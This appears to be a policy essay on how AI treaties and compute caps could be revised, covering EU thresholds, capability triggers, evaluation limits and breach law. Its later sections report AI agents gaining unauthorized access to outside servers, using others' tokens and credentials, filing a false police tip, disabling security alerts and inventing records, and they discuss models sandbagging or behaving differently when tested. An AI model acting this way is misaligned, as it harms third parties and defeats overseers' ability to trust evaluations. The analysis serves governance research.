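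The overall pace may have changed too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a g of 3 would become 9, because each year would bring two years' worth of progress. There would then be half as much time to review and change a cap.

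### Europe's power to change its threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as improvements in algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers that a law has given it. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period either can extend to six.

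L could therefore be well under a year, but the Act sets no R, because "when necessary" doesn't specify a date. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 kept the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have amended it since. If 10^25 was right when the Act entered into force in August 2024, and g has been 3, developers now need only about 8 × 10^23 operations to reach the same capability.

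An outdated threshold does less harm here than it would in a ban, because the Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't one. Companies may also want the threshold raised as larger training runs bring more models above 10^25.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

Parties could agree in advance that their cap will fall threefold every year. Nobody would have to vote on each cut, and developers would know the limit years ahead. But the parties would have to guess g. After three years, the cap would be about 37 times too loose if g turned out to be 10, and more than three times too strict if it turned out to be 2.

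Even a good forecast of AI progress can become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its AI capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. If developers had scheduled rule changes using the trend through March, their schedule would have started falling behind within weeks.

A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. After eight annual threefold cuts, a cap of 10^27 would be about 1.5 × 10^23. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could exceed that in a year. The Scher draft would allow anyone to keep a cluster of that size outside monitored facilities.

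### Linking the cap to a measurement

The parties could measure g instead of guessing it. Every few months, a joint laboratory might train a model to the same test score using the best known methods, and the cap would fall by the same factor as the compute required. But the best methods are often secret, and a developer that reported a tenfold saving in compute would lower its own cap tenfold, so it would have a strong reason not to report it.

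In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits on the results of training, based on perplexity (another way of expressing pre-training loss) and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A better pre-training method would bring a developer to the limit sooner but would not loosen it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal includes no first limit or date.

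A limit on loss alone would miss gains from reasoning methods, which greatly increase what a model can do without reducing its loss. Such a limit would hardly have restrained OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Companies also use different test data and divide text into different units, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft's published score of 0.819 is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same method of dividing text. A limit would also reverse the usual incentive, since a developer would benefit from choosing test data on which its model did badly.

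### Acting when a model passes a test

An agreement could tighten its cap as soon as any model passes a named test, such as taking over a defended network unaided. This would work whether the ability came from more computation, better data or a new way of reasoning. But the cap would tighten only after someone had built the model, and tests also go out of date. If negotiators had chosen The Last Ones as the test early in 2026, the cap would have tightened in April, and choosing Zero Energy would have delayed that by only a few months.

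Imprecise tests also make it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a line. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had no good way to find its upper limit. If a trigger were set at 24 hours, parties could disagree about whether the model had passed it. A model that behaves differently during tests would make such a disagreement even harder to settle.

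### Giving a body the power to adjust

A standing body could weigh all this evidence together and respond to events that no formula covers. It could also act quickly, as the Director-General could under the Scher draft's emergency power. But the European example suggests that a power without a deadline may go unused. Requiring the body to confirm or change the number every quarter, and to publish its reasons, would make it justify leaving the number unchanged.

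The body would need information that companies guard closely. METR had deep access for its study of Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress further. If other parties could not see such evidence, they would have to take the body's decisions on trust, and would probably want to restrict its power, for example to tenfold changes in a year. If g were 10, that limit would only just let the body keep up.

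### The case against constant revision

Developers cannot plan around a number that changes every month. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 over 90 to 100 days. With monthly changes, a run that was lawful when it began could become unlawful before it ended. The parties could exempt runs already under way, but that would add about three months to L. If g were 10 and they wanted to keep drift within threefold, they would have less than three months left to gather evidence and decide. Developers that expected a cut would also hurry to start large runs before it took effect.

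Frequent changes also make verification harder. Inspectors would have to determine which version of the rule applied to each run, and a new definition of training might require new monitoring tools. A developer that exceeded the current cap could plausibly claim that it had followed the previous month's.

Parties that revise a cap too often may also be responding to noise. If g is 3, a cap drifts by a factor of only 1.3 in three months. If each quarterly estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, many of the changes will correct errors in the previous estimate. Noise favours later renegotiation in Koremenos's model for the same reason.

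Combining a schedule with a standing body would reduce the number of revisions. If the cap automatically fell threefold each year and g were 10, it would in effect loosen by a factor of 3.3 a year instead of 10. The parties could then keep the drift within threefold by reviewing and correcting the schedule within eleven months, compared with under six for a fixed cap. Three of those eleven months could cover runs already under way, leaving eight to gather evidence, decide and give notice. A capability trigger could handle dangers that cannot wait that long.

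## What if developers cannot tell what their systems can or will do?

A capability trigger or a standing body can correct an outdated limit only if someone knows what the newest models can do. A clause that takes effect when a model shows "dangerous capability", or that loosens a limit once developers achieve "adequate safety", is no more reliable than the tests used to apply it. A developer of learned systems can also intend to keep a rule and later discover that its own model broke it.

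### Looking harder changes the answer

In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. The first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first filtering them to the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

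Treaty reviews at the end of March and June would both have found nothing, although the first incident happened in January. Anthropic says it used a quicker method for its first scan partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents soon. Prompt reports are therefore likely to be incomplete, and an agreement that requires them should let developers correct them later without penalty.

The kind of test also affects which problems developers find. A model may answer one question safely but give harmful information after a user gradually changes the context. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-question tests can miss this, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests with "auditor" agents that study a model's response, change the task and try again. These agents have caught models using other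 people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

Rare failures are the hardest to find. Suppose a model does something prohibited in one of every 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures, and would need to test about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks a week, it would fail about 100 times a week. Finke likewise notes that a model is used for more hours in ordinary use than the 3,000 hours of testing in the earlier example.

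### Tests that models recognise

Additional testing is less useful if models behave differently when they recognise a test. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered it possible that its models do this more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without a person's instruction. A low score could then mean that the model lacks an ability or that it did not use it.

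Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being evaluated, and found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Parties cannot fix this by subtracting a standard safety margin from every score, because they do not know whether the score is too high or too low.

Models that did better in OpenAI's tests tended to do better in real use. A clause could therefore compare models instead of setting an absolute pass mark, for example by requiring that a new model bypass restrictions no more often than a named older one. But OpenAI warns that newer models may easily recognise as artificial an environment that seemed realistic enough for the previous generation, so the comparison would be least reliable between generations, where an agreement would most need it.

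### When a review teaches little

Conjecture F1 links greater uncertainty about the world to more flexibility, but a planned review is valuable only if the parties learn something before it. In Koremenos's model, noise slows that learning but does not stop it, because the research venture stays the same from one period to the next. AI developers, however, collect evidence about models that they will soon replace, and OpenAI cautions that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next. Developers who are unsure whether a limit is right may therefore also lack the evidence to review it reliably.

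In the earlier two-period example, a review had to be right five-sixths of the time before the developers would sign. That figure treated both kinds of error alike. Suppose now that a misplaced cap is one that allows dangerous models. A false alarm makes the developers abandon a good cap, and a missed danger makes them stay under a bad one. If f is the chance of a false alarm under a good cap and m is the chance of missing the danger under a bad one, the agreement is worth

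2 − 5f − 7m

to each developer. If m is above two-sevenths, or about 29 percent, the developers should not sign even if the review never raises a false alarm.

The developers might try to reduce m by running three tests and leaving the agreement if any test detects danger. Suppose each test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger, and the whole review still costs each developer 1.

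| Review | False alarms | Missed dangers | Value to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 30% | −0.6 |
| Three tests with unrelated errors | 27.1% | 2.7% | 0.5 |
| Three tests that miss the same dangers | 27.1% | 30% | −1.5 |

Adding two more tests saves the agreement if the tests' errors are unrelated. If all three miss the same dangers, the extra tests only add false alarms, and the developers do worse than they would with one test. A model that can tell when it is being tested could cause all three to miss the same dangers. Parties should therefore value a different source of evidence, such as records of real use, more than another test of the same type.

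Better accuracy may also be worth more than frequent reviews. In the two-period example, raising accuracy by ten percentage points is worth 1.2 to each developer, more than the review costs. Noise does less damage to flexibility provisions that don't require the parties to agree about the evidence. A party can use a withdrawal clause on its own judgement, and temporarily lowering a cap can give everyone time to run better tests.

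### When a developer's own model breaks a rule

Koremenos and colleagues describe noise as the difficulty of observing others' actions clearly. An AI developer can have the same difficulty with its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that nobody at the company wanted. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies.

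Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. A research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens to reach public data that normally required a fee. Many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

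In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

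Anthropic signed the White House Accord ten days before it published the report. The accord has no provision on breach, so it leaves open whether a future incident would count as breaking the promise to keep models out of other systems or only as a sign that the controls need work.

### Breach, excuse or reason for a review?

Suppose an agreement forbids developers to let their models use other people's computers without permission. A developer whose model exploited a university server could argue that it never intended the model to do so. That argument would carry little weight under either contract or treaty law.

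| Question | Contract between companies | Treaty between states |
|---|---|---|
| Does a breach require intent? | Generally not in American or English law | Generally not, unless the duty itself makes intent a condition |
| What can excuse a failure? | Some events outside the party's control, including any that the contract lists | An irresistible force or unforeseen event outside the state's control that makes compliance materially impossible |
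| Whose acts count? | Those of the company and people acting for it | Those of state bodies, even when officials disobey orders, but usually not those of private companies |
| When may the others end the deal? | After a sufficiently serious breach | After a material breach, under the conditions in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention |

German contract law gives more weight to fault. A party that fails to perform generally owes damages only if it was at fault, but the law presumes fault unless that party proves otherwise.

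Force majeure is a legal excuse based on an outside event. It might cover a state whose military aircraft strays into foreign airspace in a storm. A misbehaving model is different because the developer trained it, gave it instructions and connected it to the internet. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer would also struggle to call such behaviour unforeseen.

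Human mistakes contributed to the January incident. A configuration error had connected the model to the internet, and the model had tried eight times to abandon an impossible task but could not exit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' ‘biased reasoning’*. It then attacked an outside organization's machine. Only 1 percent of the blocks of its written reasoning mentioned that the machine might belong to an unrelated organization. Anthropic attributes its models' harmful actions partly to "recklessness", but a court applying a contract would examine the company's precautions, not the model's state of mind.

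A treaty would also need to close a gap in government responsibility. If a private developer's model entered a foreign system, the developer's government would usually be responsible only if it had failed to take the care that international law required. A treaty could instead make each government responsible for every frontier model on its territory, but governments would accept that only if they had enough control over the developers.

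An agreement should treat a model's accidental violation of its terms as a breach by the developer. If accidents were a complete excuse, a developer that wanted a rival's data could give a model a vague task, leave its restrictions loose and blame the model for the result. Rivals would find this as hard to disprove as governments find it to check each other's claims of political pressure over trade. But if every accident let the other parties leave, the agreement might collapse within weeks. A moderate rule would require the developer to repair the damage and, if the harm was serious, undergo a review. The other parties could suspend their duties only if the developer hid the incident or let it recur.

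A reporting deadline could also have perverse effects. If Anthropic had been required to report the false tip within seven days of its being sent, it would have been 65 days late by the time it found the problem. If the seven days began when a developer discovered a problem, the developer could avoid reporting by never looking for one. The parties could start the seven days at discovery and require developers to search their records on a fixed schedule.

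### Experts and embedded evaluators

An expert panel could decide whether the evidence justifies changing a limit. Finke objects that a government may weigh the dangers differently, for instance by worrying more about mass unemployment than rogue AI. The government may also be more or less cautious than the panel, and would then see the panel's power as a loss of sovereignty.

Governments could ask the panel narrower questions. Finke suggests asking whether developers can mathematically prove that a system meets safety requirements, or explain its outputs through a complete set of understandable features inside the model. However, many developers consider provably safe AI unattainable, and nobody has defined the second standard precisely enough for a treaty. More modestly, the panel could estimate how often a test misses dangers and let governments decide how much risk to accept.

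Outside evaluators who work inside the companies would have better evidence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents and examine both how a company trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing material for an outside evaluator, so outside scrutiny can improve a company's own search for incidents.

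Evaluators who depend on a company for access and future work may hesitate to criticize it. The parties to an agreement could reduce that pressure by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves and rotating them among companies. Evaluators would still have to use imperfect tests, so they would be better at finding what a company conceals than at eliminating errors in the assessments.

### Counting incidents

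An agreement could tighten automatically after a set number of incidents, but the count would depend heavily on who was counting. The AI Risk Repository counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, according to Finke. News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. The larger figure includes unsuccessful attempts to bypass restrictions, and some of the incidents came from tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. The second count would have set off a trigger of 1,000 incidents a year, but the first would not have.

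A simple count of incidents would also penalize the developers that search most carefully. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading companies have had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed. The parties could address this by counting only severe events, such as a model taking control of an outside system, and by requiring every developer to search its records in the same way. They could also penalize late disclosure more heavily than the incident itself, which would make honest reporting the safer choice but would not help with incidents that nobody finds.

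### Who has to prove what?

Tests will often be inconclusive, so an agreement needs to specify who bears the burden of proof when a developer proposes a change. Suppose developers make 100 requests to loosen a limit, and 20 of them would be unsafe to grant.

| Test result | Unsafe requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Shows danger | 8 | 4 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 30 |
| Shows safety | 2 | 46 |

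If opponents must prove danger, the parties grant every request except those in the first row, so they approve 12 unsafe requests and refuse 4 safe ones. If developers must prove safety, the parties grant only the requests in the last row, so they approve 2 unsafe requests and refuse 34 safe ones. Putting the burden on developers prevents 10 unsafe approvals but also leads the parties to refuse 30 more safe requests. It is the better rule if an unsafe approval does more than three times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. With noisier tests, more requests will fall in the middle row, and the burden of proof will matter more.

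Anthropic applied a small version of this rule to itself. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like that in its report. According to Search Engine Journal, the new measures blocked every reported case when the company tested them. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and it will decide for itself when the evidence is good enough to restore access.

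The main objection is that nobody may ever be able to prove that an advanced model is safe, which would make a temporary limit permanent. The parties could lower that risk by agreeing in advance what evidence will be enough and loosening the limit in stages. For instance, they could first allow a larger model to do medical research on computers without internet access. If they cannot agree even on the evidence for a first stage, the burden of proof amounts to a ban, and they should decide openly whether they want one.

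### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal is to build compliance into AI agents, systems that can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* defines a treaty-following agent as one that loyally follows its user's instructions but refuses any action that would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent might refuse to start a training run above an agreed cap, even if its own government ordered it to. If other governments could verify that a state's agents were built this way, they might not need to inspect the state's use of them as intrusively.

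The idea extends existing methods, such as the written principles that Anthropic and OpenAI use to guide their models. But it would not cover most of today's AI developers, because the article considers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later. It argues that international law should attribute these agents' actions to the states that deploy them, so that a government could not escape responsibility by blaming its software.

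The proposal also requires developers to make a model reliably obey a rule, which they currently cannot do. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents disabled security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts. Treaties are longer and often vaguer than that instruction. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that serious technical, legal and political hurdles remain. It suggests that agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or that states could write special rules and create a tribunal for disputes. A tribunal could correct a misreading, but perhaps only after thousands of copies of an agent had acted on it.

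Flexibility provisions would make the design even harder. Agents in the article's design would follow a stable, certified text, but a cap on training might change every few months. Every agent would need the new cap on the day it took effect. If some states rejected an amendment, their agents would follow a different version.

If a treaty had an escape clause, someone would have to tell the AI agents when it applied. A state that could do this alone could lift the restriction whenever it liked, so the agents should accept a suspension only after the treaty body confirms it. The same safeguard could make notice periods more effective, because a departing state's agents would keep refusing prohibited work until the period ended. But the safeguard would fail if the state could replace those agents with ones that didn't follow the treaty.
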